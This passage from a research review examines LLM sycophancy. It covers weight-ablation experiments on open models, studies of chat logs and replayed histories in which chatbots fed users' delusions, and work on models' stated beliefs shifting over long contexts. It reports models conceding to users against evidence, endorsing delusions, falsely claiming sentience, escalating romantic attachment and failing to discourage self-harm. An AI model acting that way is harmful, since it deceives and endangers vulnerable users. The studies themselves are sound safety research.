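The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism comes from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Shapira and colleagues collected 512 cases per model in which it had given in to a user, then looked for the weights that supported those replies. If $\ell$ is the loss, which is higher the less likely the model is to produce a given reply, then setting a weight *w* to zero changes it by approximately

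$$\Delta = -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive score means removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. That is about one in ten million of the weights eligible for removal.

Both models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their general abilities barely changed. But they also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved such sources.

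The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from credible sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so an overlap of a third indicates that the mechanism is only partly shared. The shared weights can't only be copying whichever option the prompt names, because removing the first set also reduced the effect of sources that cast doubt on the model's answer without naming another.

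### Too much weight or a wish to please

Over-weighted updating explains why a professor's error persuades models more than a user's, why a better track record increases the effect, and why hiding the answer from the user makes no difference. It also fits the results of *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026). In 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, claims attributed to a document had more influence than claims attributed to a user. The further training that turns a language model into an assistant strengthened this preference. In the Llama family, the ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 to 0.85. We would expect the ratio to rise if that training mainly taught models to please users. But the training also teaches other things, such as using search results, and Li and colleagues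 didn't separate their effects.

The approval explanation fits the 25-turn conversations better than updating does. A weaker reply was more likely after an emotional appeal than after any other kind of pressure, even though a user's feelings are not evidence about how traffic lights work. Updating also does not easily explain a reply that contradicts the reasoning behind it. If the user's claim had changed the model's estimate of what is true, the reasoning should normally show the change.

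Islam and colleagues found that sycophantic answers nearly always followed sycophantic reasoning. This seems to contradict the last point, but the two studies looked for different things. Tang and colleagues checked whether the correct position appeared anywhere in the reasoning, while Islam and colleagues checked whether the reasoning conceded to the user. Reasoning that states the right answer and then concedes would meet both criteria. Islam and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in some of the worst cases with what the same model had written without pressure. This restored 79.2% of the right answers on maths problems and 31.4% on tissue samples, so the reasoning did influence the answer.

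Some results don't fit either explanation easily. If models simply add up apparent support, fake evidence should strengthen a claim, but it did so only in the user's first message and not after the model had answered. A model that weighs evidence more carefully might treat a dubious citation as a reason for suspicion, but then it's unclear why the order should matter so much. Neither explanation fits well with the increase in agreement after an invented conversation, since that conversation contains no evidence about the question or information about the user.

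The two explanations are also compatible. Training on approval may lead models to give users' claims too much weight, and updating may be how those claims change the models' answers. The evidence for updating is strongest when a user makes a single assertion about a factual question. There is more reason to think that accommodation plays a separate part when a user is upset and keeps pressing the claim. Shapira and colleagues themselves found no consistent sign that the weights behind factual sycophancy also support flattery or excessive validation, so one explanation may not cover all sycophancy.

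Shapira and colleagues tested several ways to make models agree less with users. The more a method reduced agreement, the more it tended to reduce the use of credible sources (the correlation was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones). Pulipaka and colleagues tested an accuracy prompt that told models to change their position only for new evidence. Sycophancy fell sharply, and the test recorded no failures to accept evidence. But a model that rejected a user's good evidence would probably have passed, because the judge bases its score on claims that unduly favour the user.

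## Very long chats: replayed histories and real logs

The longest of the pressure tests stops after 25 turns. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who exchanged hundreds or thousands of messages with a chatbot and developed delusions, for instance that it was conscious or that they had received a revelation. Some needed psychiatric hospital care, and several died. In such chats, the false belief usually builds up over many messages, supported by the model's own earlier replies, rather than appearing as a single claim that the model can accept or reject.

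### Logs from people who came to harm

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers defined 28 codes, such as the chatbot misrepresenting itself as sentient, and had a language model decide which applied to each message.

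More than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic. The 70% figure covers much more than factual sycophancy. The most common form, found in 36.3% of chatbot messages, was summarizing what the user had just said. In these summaries, the chatbots often went further than the user had, telling people that they were unique or that their ideas had grand implications.

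After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. The pattern was similar for messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities, or attached grand significance to something. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages.

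The logs can't show whether declarations of love keep people talking, because someone already absorbed in a chatbot would probably both declare love and keep writing. They also can't show how common such conversations are, because Moore and colleagues found many of their participants through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others through news stories. Someone who received the same replies and wasn't harmed would not be in the sample.

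*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, which was about 560,000 of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate uses a broad definition and includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.

### One history, five models

The replay method can separate causes that are mixed together in real logs. A model retains nothing between replies, so researchers can place any recorded conversation before a test message, and the model will continue it as if the earlier replies were its own. If researchers give several models the same recording, cut off at the same points, only the model and the amount of history vary.

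Nicholls and colleagues used a recorded conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who becomes convinced that he lives in a computer simulation. GPT-5 Instant replied through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. The conversation lasted 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens. By turn 50, the two were using the simulation to explain odd things Lee had seen. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness. It was helping Lee log evidence for the simulation, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

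In December 2025, the researchers gave five models either no chat history, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a worrying message from Lee. In one message he wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he plans to hide his ideas from his psychiatrist. They used twelve of these messages with all three history lengths and four only with the full history.

Human raters scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 on eight behaviours. The risk score averages four of them: accepting the delusion, adding to it, giving advice on acting on it, and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score averages the other four: challenging the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help, and calming the situation.

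| Model | Risk | Safety | Risk with more history | Safety with more history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Rose | No clear change |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Rose | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | No clear change | Rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Fell | Rose |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 without history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's also tended to rise, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance. Its score had less room to rise because it was already 1.65 without history. By contrast, 50 turns of history raised the safety score of GPT-5.2 Instant from 1.71 to 2.71 and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 1.96 to 2.79.

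The averages for the full history are slightly misleading. They match the overall scores only if they include three messages that the models didn't get at the shorter lengths, one of which hints at suicide. But the statistical tests used only the 12 shared messages, and GPT-4o and Gemini still became clearly riskier.

In one message, Lee asked whether the chatbot had been sending thoughts directly into his mind. Gemini denied it when given the message without history and confirmed it after the full conversation. Lee also asked for experiments to test the simulation. Without history, GPT-5.2 Instant suggested some that might disprove his idea. After 50 turns, it refused and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk.

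A delusional conversation can make a model safer because it contains signs that the user is unwell. Lee's messages are fairly good evidence of this, though poor evidence about the nature of reality. A model that weighs earlier statements well should respond more cautiously as these signs accumulate, and Claude and GPT-5.2 did. But the chatbot's replies also set an example of playing along, which GPT-4o and Gemini mostly followed.

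Gemini often opposed a harmful plan without questioning the belief behind it. After 50 turns, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers because they would help him catalogue glitches in the simulation. That is better than advising him to stop, but the advice depends on a false premise, and Lee could abandon it as soon as he decided the simulation worked differently. Claude occasionally did the same. In one reply, it discouraged Lee from recruiting followers but assured him his awakening was real.

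The experiment was small, with one invented user and one reply from each model to each message at each length. When the researchers repeated two of the tests five more times, Claude took the same position every time and Grok did so in four of the five. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history came before it.

Longer histories were also more extreme, so the results can't show whether length or content caused the harm. Neergaard and colleagues found that neutral turns did no harm, which suggests that content matters more. Nicholls and colleagues think the harm required both.

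### Replies that another model wrote

GPT-5 Instant wrote every chatbot reply in the recording, so the experiment measures how a model continues a conversation that has already gone wrong, not whether it would have let the conversation go wrong. Claude apologised to Lee for helping to build his delusion, although it had written none of the replies.

Nicholls and colleagues respond that real users also continue old chats after a company has replaced the model. That makes recovery worth testing. But if Claude would normally have objected at turn 10, its score after 116 turns reflects a situation its users would rarely meet. The test could also make a model look better than it is, since a model may more readily reject replies that don't sound like its own.

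Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, avoided the problem by having each model write its own replies to a simulated user over 16 turns. They tested two versions of each user. In both, the user grows more distressed and eventually has thoughts of self-harm or of harming others, but only one version adds a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot is godlike.

In the delusional version, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. In the version without delusions, the rate was below 6% for every model, but this comparison means little because there was hardly any delusion to confirm.

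Suggestions of outside help are a fairer comparison, because the user needed help in both versions. Adding the delusion made these suggestions up to 4.5 times rarer, even though the models recognised the distress about equally well. As with the contradictory tax cases, the models didn't always act on a problem they had noticed. Having them assess the user's distress before each reply didn't help when the user was delusional. Having them check for delusional beliefs and giving them guidance on how to respond reduced the confirmations but didn't restore normal rates of intervention.

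These results support the division that Nicholls and colleagues found between models. They don't show that it would last for 116 turns.

### Adding hundreds of real messages

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) applied the replay method to real chats from 18 people in the same collection of logs. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages and had each model answer every user message in turn. Each test continued from the original chat, so a model's new replies never became part of the history. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed the behaviour for which the researchers had chosen the excerpt. Its labels are only moderately reliable, since the judging method had matched human labels 77.9% of the time.

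The table shows how often the models displayed three behaviours, as a percentage of replies:

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Used metaphysical themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 80.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 85.3 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 92.6 |

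GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often in the replay. This is probably mainly because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and some of that behaviour would disappear on a second run by chance. The original chats may also have included hidden instructions or memories from other conversations that the replay lacked. If so, the test underestimates how often models endorse delusions in real use.

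To measure the effect of history, Moore and colleagues added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation and tested GPT-5.4 again. They estimated the chance *y* that a reply shows a given behaviour with

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\,\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon$$

where *N* is the number of added messages and *p* is the share of earlier chatbot replies that already showed the same behaviour. The term $\beta_d$ is therefore the effect of 100 more messages when *p* stays the same. For the category the researchers call delusional, it was about 4 percentage points. For romantic or friendly attachment, it was about 6 points, and for discouraging self-harm or violence, about −4 points. Sycophancy didn't clearly change. In the excerpts about self-harm, the share of replies that failed to discourage it rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

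Moore and colleagues conclude that depth has an effect beyond the chatbot's accumulated replies. The formula only partly supports this, because *p* tracks one behaviour at a time and leaves out everything the user wrote. Adding 400 messages to an excerpt also adds about 200 from a user in a worsening state, so the effect of length alone could be smaller.

The *DelusionEval* result seems to contradict the finding that GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more history. The two studies tested different models, but their designs probably explain more of the difference. Nicholls and colleagues started from a message with no history, and GPT-5.2 improved within the first 50 turns and then levelled off. *DelusionEval* started from an excerpt of up to 20 messages and added hundreds more. A model could become safer as the first signs of illness appear, then slowly become less safe as the conversation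 continues. This is a guess, because neither team tested one model over the whole range.

The test messages also differ. Each of Lee's is several sentences long and presents an obvious danger, whereas some of the real ones are as short as "Of course." A message like that adds no evidence of a problem, so the reply depends more on the tone of the conversation so far.

A higher delusional score in *DelusionEval* also doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 accepted more false beliefs. The category combines the three behaviours in the table with exaggerated claims about the chatbot's abilities. Without added messages, metaphysical themes accounted for about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's score, and endorsing delusions accounted for almost none of it. Talking about souls and hidden patterns may well encourage a delusional user, but it is different from endorsing a false belief, such as by telling Lee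 that he can edit reality.

### The same model in two interfaces

Both replay studies sent text to the models through a programming interface (API), bypassing the chat application that people normally use. The application can add hidden instructions, filters and other layers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Princeton University, compared the API with the application.

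Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user who brought up conspiracies, signs of mania or homemade scientific theories. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through each interface. For the chat interface, research assistants copied every message between the models by hand. They also graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including disagreement and referrals to outside help.

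ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface as in the chat application. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the application. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, behaving better through the programming interface. No simple correction can therefore turn a replay score into an estimate for the application. ChatGPT-5 behaved better than ChatGPT-4o in both settings, and in the chat application ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour.

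The date of a test mattered even more. An earlier benchmark sent the same opening messages through the API in August 2025, soon after ChatGPT-5 launched, and recorded about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues tested under the same model name in October and found roughly the reverse. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, so a general change in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI had probably updated ChatGPT-5 without changing its name.

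The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination. The two human graders also agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). Because the conversations were not replays, a small difference in an early reply could send two of them in different directions, which may have magnified the gaps.

Twenty turns may also be too few, and a good score at that length is weak evidence about what happens after a hundred. GPT-5 Instant did comparatively well in this audit, but it also became Anima over 116 turns with Lee in September 2025. The two results are compatible, because a researcher was deliberately steering that conversation and OpenAI may have changed the model by October.

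Averages over a conversation can hide changes within it. In the chat application, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. But ChatGPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern is much more useful to someone whose condition is getting worse.

### When a model's opinion shifts

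Long conversations can also move a model on questions where nobody is deluded. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the question again. What they call a belief is just the answer *y* to a question *x*. A shift is a change in that answer once the context *c* has accumulated:

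$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\rightarrow\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

In the discussions, two models argued for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or about whether to comply with a possibly unsafe request. In some, both tried to convince each other, and in others only one did, for instance by presenting relevant facts. In the reading tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched the subject online, before answering survey questions on topics such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed sides:

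| Model | Two-sided debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

These figures don't measure how often models accepted something false, because most of the moral and political questions have no agreed answer. Changing one's mind after ten rounds of argument can also be reasonable. A model that adopts a user's view on whether it is fair to leave a cousin off the wedding guest list hasn't accepted a falsehood, as it would have by agreeing that antibiotics cure flu.

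Some of the shifts may have been towards caution. Geng and colleagues chose unsafe requests that one model accepted and another refused, and report that Claude's refusals tended to persuade the other model that a request was harmful.

A two-way choice also exaggerates small movements, and a model that answered by tossing a coin would appear to shift 50% of the time. A fair baseline would ask the same question twice with nothing in between, and the main results don't include one. The researchers did use a finer scale, from 0 for complete agreement with one side to 100 for complete agreement with the other, and calculated

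$$d = s\,(y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}})$$

where *s* is +1 if the model started below 50 and −1 if it started above. A model that moves from 70 to 40 gets +30, and one that moves from 70 to 80 gets −10. GPT-5 averaged +29.2 after debates, so it did more than waver around the midpoint. Part of that movement would occur even in a model that answered at random, since a high first answer is likely to precede a lower one.

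The amount of text mattered in some of the tests. In the one-sided discussions, most changes in stated opinion came in the first few rounds, but changes in behaviour, measured by which action or software tool a model chose for a task, kept growing with further rounds. Longer readings from two conservative books generally produced larger shifts, while readings from two progressive books had either an early effect or none. The models' initial answers leaned progressive, so they had further to move in the conservative direction.

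Geng and colleagues suggest that the general framing of a text shifts a model's answers more than any particular facts in it. Hiding up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the shifts. But a text of 80,000 words has several thousand sentences, so most of the argument would have remained. In this smaller test, the ten most relevant conservative sentences alone changed 76.7% of Grok 4's answers, compared with 90% for the full texts, so a few pointed sentences were apparently enough to produce most of the effect.
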